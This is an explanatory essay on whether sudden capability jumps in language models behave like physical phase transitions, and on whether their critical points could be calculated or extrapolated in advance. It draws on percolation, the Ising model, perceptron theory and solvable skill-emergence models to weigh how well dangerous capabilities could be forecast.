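# What computable critical points would imply for predicting dangerous AI capability jumps

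## What does it mean to call a capability jump a phase transition?

A phase transition is a change in the state of a large system, such as water freezing or heated iron losing its magnetism, that sets in at a definite value of some quantity such as temperature. Physicists call that value the critical point, and for many systems they can calculate it before anyone has heated or cooled a sample that far. Artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed the term to describe a pattern in large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can then answer questions, translate or write code. As developers built larger models, performance on some tasks stayed near chance across a wide range of sizes, then rose to a useful level over a small further increase in size. If these capability jumps were phase transitions in the physicist's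 sense, researchers might be able to predict where the next one will occur, including a jump in a dangerous capability.

### Compute, tokens, steps and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which start out random. During training the developer feeds the function text cut into tokens (short words, or fragments of longer ones), and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the function gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. One adjustment is a training step. Each step uses one batch of text, so if batch size is counted in tokens,

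tokens = steps × batch size.

A run of 100,000 steps with batches of 3 million tokens, for example, gets through 300 billion tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the whole run consumes. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it as

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four.

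One can run the rule backwards on the figures that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) compiled in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the most-cited paper on capability jumps. They listed abilities together with the model in which each first appeared. Dividing compute by six times the parameters gives a rough figure for the training text:

| Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied tokens | Ability first seen at this scale |
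|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | about 300 billion | 3-digit addition and subtraction |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 300 billion | 4–5-digit addition and subtraction |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 300 billion | truthful answers (TruthfulQA) |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | about 1.2 trillion | exam questions in 30 subjects (from MMLU) |

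The two GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so in that family more compute meant more parameters. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. A compute threshold therefore does not specify the model's size or how much text it was trained on.

Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. For each token one takes the probability that the model had given to it, takes the natural logarithm, reverses the sign, and averages over a long text. The unit is the nat. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 per cent. (Some papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the loss, here about 7.4.) Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. In its simplest form it reads

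L(C) = E + a·C⁻ᵇ,

where C is compute, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and a and b are constants that a developer estimates from small, cheap runs. Wei and colleagues noted that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer can thus say fairly well, before paying for a very large model, what its loss will be.

Compute, data and training steps rise in proportion within a single run, since model size and batch size usually stay fixed, but larger models use more compute to train on the same amount of data. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer became abruptly better at using earlier text to predict later text, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By the rule above, that window lies at about 1.5–3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model of 100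 million parameters and at a hundred times as much for a model of 10 billion. Anyone tracking only compute would therefore see the jump occur at different points for different model sizes, even if it always occurred after the same number of tokens.

Loss can also serve as an index. The same review describes a model's score on an emergent task as staying at chance until pretraining loss crosses a critical value. Wei and colleagues plotted exam scores against both perplexity and compute. The two sets of curves looked similar, but they warned that the correlation between perplexity and compute might not hold for new kinds of model.

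### One term, two expectations

Loss is predictable, but some abilities attracted attention because they did not follow it. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* gives the standard case: GPT-3 models from 100 million up to 13 billion parameters added multi-digit numbers at roughly chance level, and at that point performance jumped. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In an explainer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's claims depend on both. These are separate properties, since an event such as an eclipse can be sudden and still perfectly predictable.

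Wei and colleagues introduce the term "phase transition" right after their definition, and describe it as a dramatic change in overall behaviour that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". For example, on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing even at their largest, around 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was to blame, and proposed a different design. Google then trained PaLM with the old design and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It did better than guessing, which showed that GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from the flat part of the curve.

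Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) take nearly the opposite view of the term. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, they use a theory of random networks to predict how the onset of an ability in a small model shifts with its data. They write that "the whole point" of phase-transition theory is to predict the point of emergence. On this view, calling a jump a phase transition is good news because it suggests that the jump can be predicted.

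For their definition of a phase transition, Wei and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, two physicists who studied early AI systems, including search programs. *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence* (Luu, 2017) goes through the derivation. Suppose a program looks for one item in a branching tree of options, and a rule of thumb eliminates most of the wrong branches at each fork. If each node has b branches and a wrong one survives with probability p, the effective branching ratio is z = bp. A wrong turn then leads into a subtree with an average of 1 + z + z² + … nodes. That sum equals 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1, and grows without limit once z reaches 1. The critical point is therefore z = 1, and it can be located from b and p. With ten branches per node, search becomes hopeless in a deep tree once the rule lets through one wrong branch in ten. *Observation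 of Phase Transitions in Spreading Activation Networks* (Shrager, Hogg and Huberman, 1987) reported that simulations of another kind of AI network had confirmed an abrupt change predicted by theory. Watching small examples would not have revealed these changes, but a page of algebra was enough to predict them.

Both expectations can be right, because they concern different methods. Wei and colleagues deny that one can extrapolate the task score, and a flat line at chance level indeed contains nothing to extrapolate. Lubana and colleagues hope for a theory of what the model is learning, or for a measurement of something other than the score. Wei and colleagues tried one such measurement, the loss on six of the tasks. The loss improved in models whose scores were still flat, but it did not let them predict where the scores would rise.

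Phase transitions matter to safety researchers because developers rely on early tests to learn about a large model. They test smaller models before building it, and they test checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, argues that phase transitions make both kinds of test less informative. If a hazardous ability can appear after a small increase in scale or training time, finding no hazardous ability in an intermediate checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model, and scaling laws fitted to smaller models give limited insight into larger ones. Phase transitions also matter for regulation, since risk-based rules for AI assume, as Lubana and colleagues observe, that somebody can anticipate what a system will be able to do.

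### A steep curve and a strict transition

Most writers on language models use "phase transition" to mean only a steep curve. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor from whose work Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence, uses the term only for sharp changes in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. His four examples include storage becoming cheap enough to make machine learning practical, which he dates to around 1995. Barez and colleagues state that they use the term broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or internal structure, without assuming that these are discontinuous. This loose reading is fine as long as nobody draws strict conclusions from it. The review *Emergence* (2025) comes close to doing so when it calls the term "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with having made it rigorous. Wei and colleagues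 had plotted scores against scale and found steep rises, which support only the loose reading.

Calling a capability jump a phase transition in the strict sense requires naming a control parameter, which somebody turns up or down, and an order parameter, a measured quantity that is near zero on one side of the transition and clearly not on the other. For iron, these are temperature and magnetisation. Lubana and colleagues add that an order parameter should track the formation of a particular structure, as the alignment of bonds does in a crystal, which a benchmark score need not do. The change must also become sharper as the system grows.

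The search tree shows how a transition sharpens with size. In a tree cut off after d levels, the average subtree has (1 − zᵈ)/(1 − z) nodes. With ten levels, raising z from 0.9 to 1.1 increases that number from 6.5 to about 16, which is too gradual to call a transition. With a hundred levels, the same change in z increases it from 10 to about 138,000. Only an infinite tree has a true break at z = 1, and in finite trees the break is rounded. Luu describes the same rounding in simulations by Shrager and colleagues, whose networks had only 100 nodes. The change set in somewhat beyond the point calculated for an infinite network, and fluctuations grew near it. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Chover (1987) proved that transitions must exist in infinite arrays that model brain tissue. He cautioned that finite arrays may have none in the classical sense, though their transient behaviour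 can still change in kind.

Since every real model is finite, the strict claim is that the curve gets steeper around a point that settles as the system grows. In physics, one can test this by heating a small piece of iron and then a large one, because size is separate from the control parameter, temperature. Plots like those of Wei and colleagues can't show this trend because size is already the variable on the horizontal axis. A strict claim about language models has to separate size from the control parameter, for instance by measuring performance against the amount of data for models of increasing size. Some work on neural networks does define its variables this way. In *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026) delete connections from trained networks, use the share that remains as the control parameter, and find that performance collapses in a way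 consistent with a continuous transition.

The difference between the readings matters for forecasting. A steep curve describes something that has already happened. A strict transition would come with a theory that relates small systems to large ones, which would give some reason to think that measurements made below the threshold could help locate it.

### The argument under test

The hope that phase-transition theory could give warning of dangerous capabilities rests on four premises:

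1. Capability jumps in large language models are phase transitions in the strict sense.
2. Researchers can compute the critical points from theory, or measure them on small models or early in training, before the jump occurs.
3. Developers, or whoever else needs the warning, know how far a given model is from the critical point.
4. That distance converts into warning time long enough to use.

If all four hold, dangerous jumps are forecastable in the sense that matters, with time to do something about them.

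Premise 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting a jump. A system can have a strict transition that nobody knows how to locate, and a forecaster might predict a merely steep curve correctly by some other means. Premise 1 does give a reason to expect premise 2, but that reason is only as good as the theory available for the model in question.

Premise 3 is harder to meet than it looks, because developers know their own compute, tokens and steps but the threshold moves. GPT-3 began to do the arithmetic task at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³, five times as much. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM did better than chance where larger models trained with more compute did not, perhaps because its data was better. Even for a single ability, the reported threshold can be vague. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language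 Models* (2022), a lay summary from Stanford HAI by two of the paper's authors, says written-out reasoning starts to help with school mathematics at 10²² FLOP, whereas the paper says 10²³. A tenfold difference is tolerable in a survey of examples, but it could wipe out all the warning a forecast gives. A strict transition can still have a threshold that moves. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, for example, and anyone who knows the air pressure can correct for it. But Wei and colleagues could only guess at what moved the threshold for PaLM, because retraining the model to test every difference would have been too expensive.

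Premise 4 depends on which quantity indexes the threshold, such as training compute or training steps. If the threshold is at ten times the compute of today's largest training run, someone still has to finance and build the model that would reach it. If it is a thousand steps ahead in a run already in progress, the warning lasts only as long as the hardware takes to complete those steps.

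## How do physicists find a critical point before they reach it?

Physicists can calculate a critical point exactly from a system's rules, extrapolate it from smaller versions of the system, measure it once and use a law to predict how it shifts when conditions change, or track a quantity that grows as the system approaches the transition. These methods require different kinds of knowledge, and the last works only for continuous transitions.

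Several of the examples come from percolation, the theory of random networks that Lubana and colleagues applied to emergence. Bond percolation starts with a large square grid and draws each bond between neighbouring sites with probability p. When p is small, the bonds join the sites into small clusters. Above some critical value of p, one cluster reaches across the whole grid, however large the grid is. Site percolation instead fills each site with probability p and joins filled neighbours. In both, the control parameter is p, and the order parameter is the probability that a given site belongs to the spanning cluster.

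### Exact calculation

The Ising model of a magnet is a grid of atoms, each with a spin that points up or down. Neighbours with opposite spins have more energy than neighbours with matching spins. At low temperature, most spins therefore line up and the grid is magnetic, while at high temperature heat scrambles them. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model in 1944, but Hendrik Kramers and Gregory Wannier had already found its critical temperature in 1941 without solving the full model.

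The properties of the magnet follow from a sum over all arrangements of the spins, each weighted according to its energy and the temperature. One can organise this sum by the outlines of islands of flipped spins, in which case each unit of outline contributes a factor e^(−2/T). (T is in units of the coupling between neighbours divided by Boltzmann's constant.) A different expansion, suited to high temperatures, turns the sum into one over closed loops, with a factor tanh(1/T) per unit of length. Outlines and loops are the same shapes. Apart from a smooth factor, the two sums are therefore one function with two different numbers put in, and a transition at one temperature implies another at a partner temperature where the two factors trade values. If the magnet has only one transition, it has to be its own partner:

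e^(−2/T) = tanh(1/T).

Writing x for e^(−2/T) turns this into x² + 2x − 1 = 0. Hence x = √2 − 1, and

T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

A similar argument works for bond percolation. Suppose a second grid lies over the first, shifted by half a square in each direction, so that each of its bonds crosses one bond of the first. A bond on the second grid is present only when the bond it crosses is missing. Either the first grid has a path from left to right, or the second has a path from top to bottom that blocks it. If bonds on the first grid are present with probability p, bonds on the second are present with probability 1 − p, so the two grids are statistically alike at p = 1/2. If there is a single threshold, it must be p_c = 1/2.

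The trick fails for site percolation on the same grid. A chain of empty sites blocks a path even if the chain runs diagonally, whereas a path of filled sites cannot take diagonal steps. Filled and empty sites therefore play different roles, and no symmetry determines the threshold. Newman and Ziff, in *A fast Monte Carlo algorithm for site or bond percolation*, point out that decades of effort had produced no exact solution of this problem, and no exact result for any lattice in three or more dimensions. Knowing all the rules is thus not enough to get an exact answer, even when they are as simple as those of site percolation.

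### Extrapolation from small systems

When physicists can't calculate a critical point algebraically, they study small systems and then larger ones. A system's finite size makes the transition more gradual, as in the search tree, and also shifts it. Both effects shrink as the system grows, and physicists use how they shrink to estimate the critical point. *Computing quantum phase transitions* (2007) describes this method, called finite-size scaling.

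A grid of two by two sites shows how this works. It has a filled path from top to bottom if at least one of its two columns is full, which happens with probability 2p² − p⁴. That probability reaches one half at p ≈ 0.541, a crude first estimate of the threshold. Mertens (2021), in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*, computed the same quantity exactly for grids up to 24 sites wide:

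| Width of grid | p at which a path is as likely as not |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5412 |
| 6 | 0.5797 |
| 12 | 0.5882 |
| 24 | 0.5913 |

Theory predicts that the remaining error shrinks as the width to the power −7/4, so doubling the width should divide it by about 3.36. Applying this to the last two rows gives a threshold of 0.5926. The accepted value is 0.5927, and this estimate is about eight times closer to it than the largest grid's own estimate. Using further correction terms and grids of at most 576 sites, Mertens obtained 0.592746050786, which is within 10⁻¹¹ of the best published value. Newman and Ziff had earlier obtained 0.59274621 from more than seven billion random simulations.

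The transition also sharpens as the grid grows. In two-dimensional percolation, the range of p over which a spanning cluster goes from unlikely to likely shrinks as L^(−3/4), where L is the width of the grid. If the grid is ten times wider, the range is about 18 per cent of its original size, and if the grid is a hundred times wider, about 3 per cent.

All this depends on knowing how fast the error shrinks, and bootstrap percolation shows what can go wrong without that knowledge. In this model, each site of an L by L grid starts active with probability p. Any site with at least two active neighbours then becomes active, and this repeats until nothing changes. For large grids, activity fills the whole grid when p is above about λ/ln L, where λ is a constant. Simulations of grids up to 28,800 sites wide gave an estimate for λ of 0.245 ± 0.015. Holroyd (2002) then proved in *Sharp Metastability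 Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation* that λ is π²/18, or about 0.548, which is more than twice the estimate and about twenty error bars away from it. *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation* (2007) proves that the discrepancy shrinks no faster than 1/√(ln L). Halving an error that shrinks at that rate requires quadrupling ln L, which would mean going from a grid 28,800 sites wide to one about 7 × 10¹⁷ sites wide.

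Small systems can give no hint at all of a coming transition. *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2015) constructs models of quantum particles on a grid. Their lowest-energy state is classical on every grid up to a certain size and quantum on every larger one. In one model the change comes at 15 by 15 particles. In another, whose particles have ten possible states each, it comes at a width of at least 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴. The energy needed to excite the system stays constant right up to the change, so extrapolating it gives no warning. These models are contrived, but small systems can also mislead in bootstrap percolation, which was not designed to do so.

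### One measurement and a law

Some critical points move in a way that a law describes. At its boiling point, water has the same free energy per molecule as steam. (Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, with a term for pressure, and a system at fixed temperature and pressure settles in the state where it is lowest.) If the pressure drops, the boiling temperature has to change by just enough to keep the two equal. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation expresses this condition, and for a vapour that behaves as an ideal gas it reads

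ln(P₂/P₁) = −(H/R)·(1/T₂ − 1/T₁),

where H is the heat of vaporisation and R the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. At sea level the pressure is 101.3 kilopascals, water boils at 373.15 K, and vaporising a mole of it takes about 40.7 kilojoules. For 70 kilopascals, roughly the pressure at 3,000 metres, the formula gives 362.9 K, or 89.8 °C. Measured tables give 90.0 °C.

The prediction gets less accurate further from the measured point because the heat of vaporisation changes with temperature. At 1.23 kilopascals, the same calculation gives a boiling point of about 6 °C, but water boils at 10 °C. The more basic limitation is that the calculation starts from an observed boiling point, so it can predict how a known threshold shifts under new conditions but cannot warn of a transition that nobody has seen.

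### A precursor on the near side

Physicists can forecast a continuous transition from below its critical point. The clearest case is the Bethe lattice, an infinite tree in which every site has the same number of neighbours, here three. Each site is filled with probability p, and the order parameter is the probability that a site belongs to an infinite cluster of filled sites. It is zero for every p up to 1/2, so the order parameter alone gives no warning of the transition. Above 1/2, lecture slides from the University of Lisbon give it as p·[1 − ((1 − p)/p)³], which reaches 0.42 at p = 0.6.

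The mean cluster size behaves differently. The sum is the one from Huberman and Hogg's search tree, with an effective branching ratio of 2p, so a branch that begins with a filled site contains 1/(1 − 2p) filled sites on average. The starting site has three branches, and each begins with a filled site with probability p. The mean cluster size, which *Quantum complexity phase transition in fermionic quantum circuits* (2025) gives for any number of neighbours, is therefore

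S = 1 + 3p/(1 − 2p) = (1 + p)/(1 − 2p).

It is 3.25 at p = 0.3, 7 at p = 0.4 and 74.5 at p = 0.49, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1/2. Since S becomes infinite at the threshold, 1/S falls to zero there. An observer who did not know the formula could measure 1/S at two values of p, draw a straight line through them and see where it reaches zero:

| Values of p measured | 1/S at those values | Predicted threshold |
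|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.727 and 0.500 | 0.420 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.308 and 0.143 | 0.487 |
| 0.45 and 0.48 | 0.069 and 0.027 | 0.499 |

The true value is 0.5. Even the crudest forecast is useful, and the errors here are on the safe side because each line predicts the transition too early. But the forecasts become more accurate only as the threshold gets closer, so a more accurate forecast leaves less room to act.

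A forecaster of capability jumps would want this kind of measurement, one that changes while the task score is still flat. Wei and colleagues measured a loss that did change, but they had no theory to connect its value to a threshold. On the Bethe lattice, physicists know from theory that 1/S is the right quantity to plot and that it approaches zero along a nearly straight line.

### Shared exponents, separate thresholds

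The line is nearly straight because S grows as 1/(p_c − p) near the threshold. In general, S grows as 1/(p_c − p)^γ, where γ is a critical exponent, a number that describes how steeply a quantity rises or falls near a continuous transition. On the Bethe lattice γ is 1, but in two dimensions it is 43/18, or about 2.39, so 1/S flattens out as it approaches zero. If that power law held exactly for site percolation on the square grid, a straight line through the values at p = 0.393 and 0.493 would reach zero at about 0.517, well below the true threshold of 0.593. Someone who knows the exponent can correct for this by raising 1/S to the power 1/γ before drawing the line.

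Physicists often know the exponent because very different systems share the same ones, a property called universality. Close to a continuous transition, the regions that fluctuate together become far larger than the distance between atoms, so the exponents stop depending on the details of the atoms. They depend mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter. Water and carbon dioxide, for instance, each have a temperature at which the difference between liquid and vapour disappears, and it does so with the same exponent in both.

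Universality does not extend to thresholds. The critical temperature is 374 °C for water and 31 °C for carbon dioxide because it depends on how strongly the molecules attract each other. In percolation on a square grid, the bond and site versions have identical exponents but thresholds of 0.5 and 0.593. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) gives the threshold for a Bethe lattice with z neighbours per site as 1/(z − 1), so going from three neighbours to four lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3, while the exponent γ remains 1.

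In AI, finding the same exponents in a small network and a large one would be good evidence that they undergo the same kind of transition. It could also help researchers extrapolate a precursor measured on the large network, but it would not give them the large network's threshold.

### First-order transitions

The precursor method does not work for boiling at ordinary pressure, which is a first-order transition. The free energy can be pictured as a landscape in which the system sits at the bottom of a valley. In a continuous transition, the valley flattens as the threshold approaches, so fluctuations grow and the system takes longer to recover from a disturbance, which is called critical slowing down. In a first-order transition, there are two valleys, one for each phase. At the threshold the second becomes the deeper one, but the first keeps its shape, so measurements of a system in the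 first valley do not reveal the second. For example, measurements of water's density at 80 °C and 90 °C, however precise, do not show that it will boil at 100 °C.

To find the threshold one has to know the free energies of both phases and work out where they cross. Standard chemical tables make this possible for water. At 25 °C, turning a mole of liquid into vapour takes 44.0 kilojoules and raises the entropy by 118.9 joules per kelvin. If both figures stayed constant, the free energies would be equal at

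T = 44,000/118.9 ≈ 370 K,

or 97 °C. That is a good forecast from 75 degrees away, but half of the data behind it describe steam. The corresponding calculation for a capability jump would need information about the state in which the network already has the capability.

A first-order transition may not happen right at its threshold, even if the threshold is correct. Very clean water in a smooth container can stay liquid above 100 °C, because steam bubbles below a certain size collapse instead of growing. Once a large enough bubble forms, the superheated water boils violently. The critical point marks where the new phase becomes favoured, but the old phase may persist beyond it for a while, and this may also happen in trained networks.

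### Where prediction fails

Even a good theory can give a poor estimate of a critical temperature. In the standard theory of conventional superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, the critical temperature is proportional to e^(−1/g), where g measures how strongly the electrons attract one another through vibrations of the crystal. If the true g is 0.33 and a physicist estimates 0.30, an error of about a tenth, the true critical temperature is 35 per cent higher than predicted. For the copper-oxide superconductors, which work at much higher temperatures, physicists have no agreed theory from which to calculate the critical temperature. Experimenters discovered those materials without such a calculation.

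Physicists also face a limit in principle, because no general algorithm can determine a material's phase diagram, even from a complete description of its interactions. Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2019) proved this in *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams* by designing a family of two-dimensional quantum materials with one adjustable parameter. The lowest-energy state encodes the run of a computer program that takes the digits of the parameter as its input. The material is in one phase if the program eventually stops and in the other if it runs forever. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program will stop, so none can decide the phase for every parameter value. The result covers a set of parameter values with positive total length, not just a few exceptional values.

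Finding a critical point can be hard even without an endless succession of phases. *The Complexity of Approximating Critical Points of Quantum Phase Transitions* (Watson and Bausch, 2021) considers systems with exactly one critical point, in which finite lattices reliably reveal the phase of the infinite lattice. An algorithm can find the critical point in such systems, but locating it even roughly is in general so hard that computer scientists expect no efficient method to exist, even on a quantum computer.

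Both proofs rule out only a method that works for every system. Watson and Bausch note that restricted families of systems may well be solvable, as the Ising magnet and bond percolation are.

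## For which neural networks has a critical point been calculated?

Researchers have calculated critical points for several small neural networks, all trained on data the researchers designed. The oldest case is the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It takes a list of N numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

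### How much a perceptron can store

Suppose someone draws P random lists of numbers, called patterns, and labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss. The problem is whether some choice of the network's N weights produces every label correctly. Because the labels follow no rule, this tests only storage. The control parameter is P/N, the number of patterns per weight.

Thomas Cover answered the question exactly in 1965. The weights define a plane through the origin that splits the patterns into two groups, and he counted the possible splits. Call their number C(P, N). When a new pattern arrives, every old split survives, and some of them become two. These are the splits whose plane can tilt until it touches the new pattern, because a slight further tilt then puts the pattern on either side. Making the plane pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are C(P, N − 1) such splits, and

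C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

Pascal's triangle follows the same rule. Solving this recurrence and dividing by the 2ᴾ possible labellings shows that the probability that a perceptron can store P random patterns equals the probability of getting fewer than N heads in P − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses, and by symmetry that probability is exactly one half. The threshold is therefore two patterns per weight.

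The change also becomes sharper as the network grows, as a strict transition should. With 10 weights, the chance of success falls only from 59 per cent at 19 patterns to 41 per cent at 21. With 1,000 weights, it falls from about 99 per cent at 1,900 patterns to 1.5 per cent at 2,100. Size is separate from the control parameter here, unlike in the plots of language models. The physicist Elizabeth Gardner reached the same threshold in 1988 using methods developed for disordered magnets, and physicists could extend her approach to networks where Cover's counting does not work.

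### Learning from a teacher

One such network is the binary perceptron, in which every weight is either +1 or −1. A network with N weights has 2ᴺ possible settings, and each random pattern rules out half of them on average, so it can't store more than about N patterns. The true limit is lower, at 0.83 patterns per weight according to *Active online learning in the binary perceptron problem* (2019). Physicists obtained this figure with the replica method, a technique for averaging over random data that long lacked a proof. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) reports that mathematicians have since proved that the change from being able to store the patterns to being unable to is sharp.

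To study generalisation rather than the storage of random labels, physicists let a second binary perceptron, the teacher, label the patterns. The student must infer the teacher's weights from the patterns and their labels. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many weight settings fit the data when there are fewer than about 1.245 examples per weight, and above that only the teacher's setting does.

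A rough count for 1,000 weights shows where such a threshold comes from. About 10¹⁸² students share 85 per cent of the teacher's weights. Each gives the same label as the teacher to about 75 per cent of random patterns, so every new example eliminates about a quarter of the remaining students. After 1,448 examples, fewer than one remains on average. Students with any other degree of similarity are eliminated sooner, so the count puts the threshold at about 1.45 examples per weight. This is 16 per cent too high because a few unusual sets of examples leave enormous numbers of students and dominate the average, which the replica method corrects for. The error is dangerous because anyone relying on the rough count would expect the transition later than it comes.

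The count also shows why the student does not approach the teacher gradually. Students that share 99 per cent of the teacher's weights are much rarer than those that share 85 per cent, and by the same arithmetic the 99-per-cent students are gone after about 850 examples. When the last of the 85-per-cent students disappears, no closer student remains except the one identical to the teacher. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review of this work, describes a discontinuous change from poor to perfect generalisation, similar to a first-order transition, with the overlap between student and teacher weights as the order parameter.

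### Two thresholds for one task

Knowing that only one setting fits is different from finding it. With 1,000 weights there are about 10³⁰¹ settings, far too many to check one by one. Practical algorithms instead keep a running estimate of every weight and improve it over and over. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) confirmed the physicists' calculations rigorously and gives both thresholds for the binary perceptron. The examples determine the teacher from 1.249 per weight, but a leading fast algorithm, generalised approximate message passing, finds it only from 1.493. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four other algorithms that work at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. For 1,000 weights, and ignoring the slight blurring at that size, this gives:

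| Number of examples | Settings that fit | Fast algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| below 1,000 | very many | find one of them |
| 1,000 to 1,249 | very many | may fail |
| 1,249 to 1,493 | only the teacher's | may fail |
| above 1,493 | only the teacher's | find it |

With 1,300 examples, the data are sufficient for perfect generalisation, but message passing still produces a student that generalises poorly. The student has no easy route to the new state, much as superheated water stays liquid above its boiling point. Learning may therefore not happen at the computed threshold, even when the threshold is correct.

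The lower number holds for every learner, since no method can identify the teacher while other settings fit equally well, but a forecaster who uses it may warn up to 244 examples too early. The higher number applies to a particular algorithm, and a better algorithm could lower it without any change in the data. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* notes that further research might close the corresponding gap in the storage problem, between the solutions that exist and those that known fast methods can find. A forecast based on today's training methods could likewise fail if better methods are found.

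Even the lower threshold depends on how the examples were chosen, since the figure of 1.25 examples per weight assumes random patterns. Better-chosen examples might lower the threshold towards one example per weight, but not below it, because each label carries at most one bit of information and the teacher's N weights contain N bits.

### Skills that arrive in order of frequency

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) calculates when a network will acquire each of several skills, whereas the student perceptron has only one thing to learn. Each input is a string of 32 bits plus a code that identifies a skill. For each skill, the correct answer depends on whether the number of ones in three fixed positions of the string is odd or even. The network is not given these positions. Skill k occurs with a frequency p_k proportional to k^−(1+α),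 where α is a positive constant, so the first skill is the most common.

To get a model that they could solve, Nam and colleagues first assumed that the correct answer to each skill was available as a ready-made component. The model only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength, R, is the product of two adjustable numbers, as in a network with two layers. Training adjusts each number at a rate proportional to the other, so growth feeds on itself:

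dR/dt = 2η·p_k·R·(S − R),

where η is the learning rate and S the full strength. While R is tiny it grows exponentially without any visible effect, then it rises steeply and levels off at S. The frequency p_k multiplies the whole right-hand side. A skill that is three times rarer therefore goes through the same curve three times more slowly, and if all skills start equally weak, the onset times follow

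t_k = t₁·k^(1+α).

A real network has to learn its components during training. To measure how much this slows learning, Nam and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a single skill, which it learned about 22 times more slowly than the formula predicted. With that one correction, the formula predicted when a network would acquire each of five skills. The constants for the other two axes were about 800 examples to learn a skill and about four hidden nodes to represent it. The single fitted parameter described in the paper is therefore one parameter for each axis, each measured on a network with one skill.

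For five skills and α = 0.6, the setting of the main experiment, these constants give:

| Skill | Share of examples | Onset in training time (first skill = 1) | Total examples needed | Hidden nodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1 | 1,350 | 4 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 3.0 | 4,090 | 8 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 5.8 | 7,830 | 12 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 9.2 | 12,400 | 16 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 13.1 | 17,700 | 20 |

The onsets are evenly spaced in width but not in time or data. If a developer added nodes at a steady rate, new skills would appear at a steady rate, but a developer who kept training the same network would wait longer for each successive skill.

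Forecasting which skill will appear next gets harder as training goes on. If the first skill appears at step 1,000, the second appears at about step 3,000, the 10th at 39,800 and the 11th at 46,400. The 100th appears at about 1,585,000 and the 101st at 1,610,000. The gap grows from 2,000 steps to 6,600 and then to 25,000, but it shrinks as a share of the training already done, from 200 per cent to 16 and then to 1.6. A 10 per cent error in the predicted time would not matter much for the second skill, but around the 100th it would cover about six skills, so a forecaster could not tell which one was about to appear.

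The model also explains how loss can fall smoothly while skills appear suddenly. When a network learns the kth skill in a long list, the remaining loss falls by a fraction of only about α/k, which is 0.6 per cent for the 100th skill. Many such small drops in succession look like a smooth power law. The 100th skill can't be picked out from the total loss, but in principle one could predict it from its own strength R, whose logarithm rises in a straight line long before the skill is usable. Two early measurements would be enough to draw the line, but they would require enough test questions for that particular skill to detect a very faint correlation with the right answers.

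Whether this counts as a strict transition in time depends on R's starting value. If R starts at a thousandth of its full value, it takes about one and a half times as long to rise from 5 to 95 per cent as it took to reach 5 per cent. If it starts at a millionth, the rise takes only about half as long as the time before it. The curve becomes a true jump only in the limit as R's starting value approaches zero.

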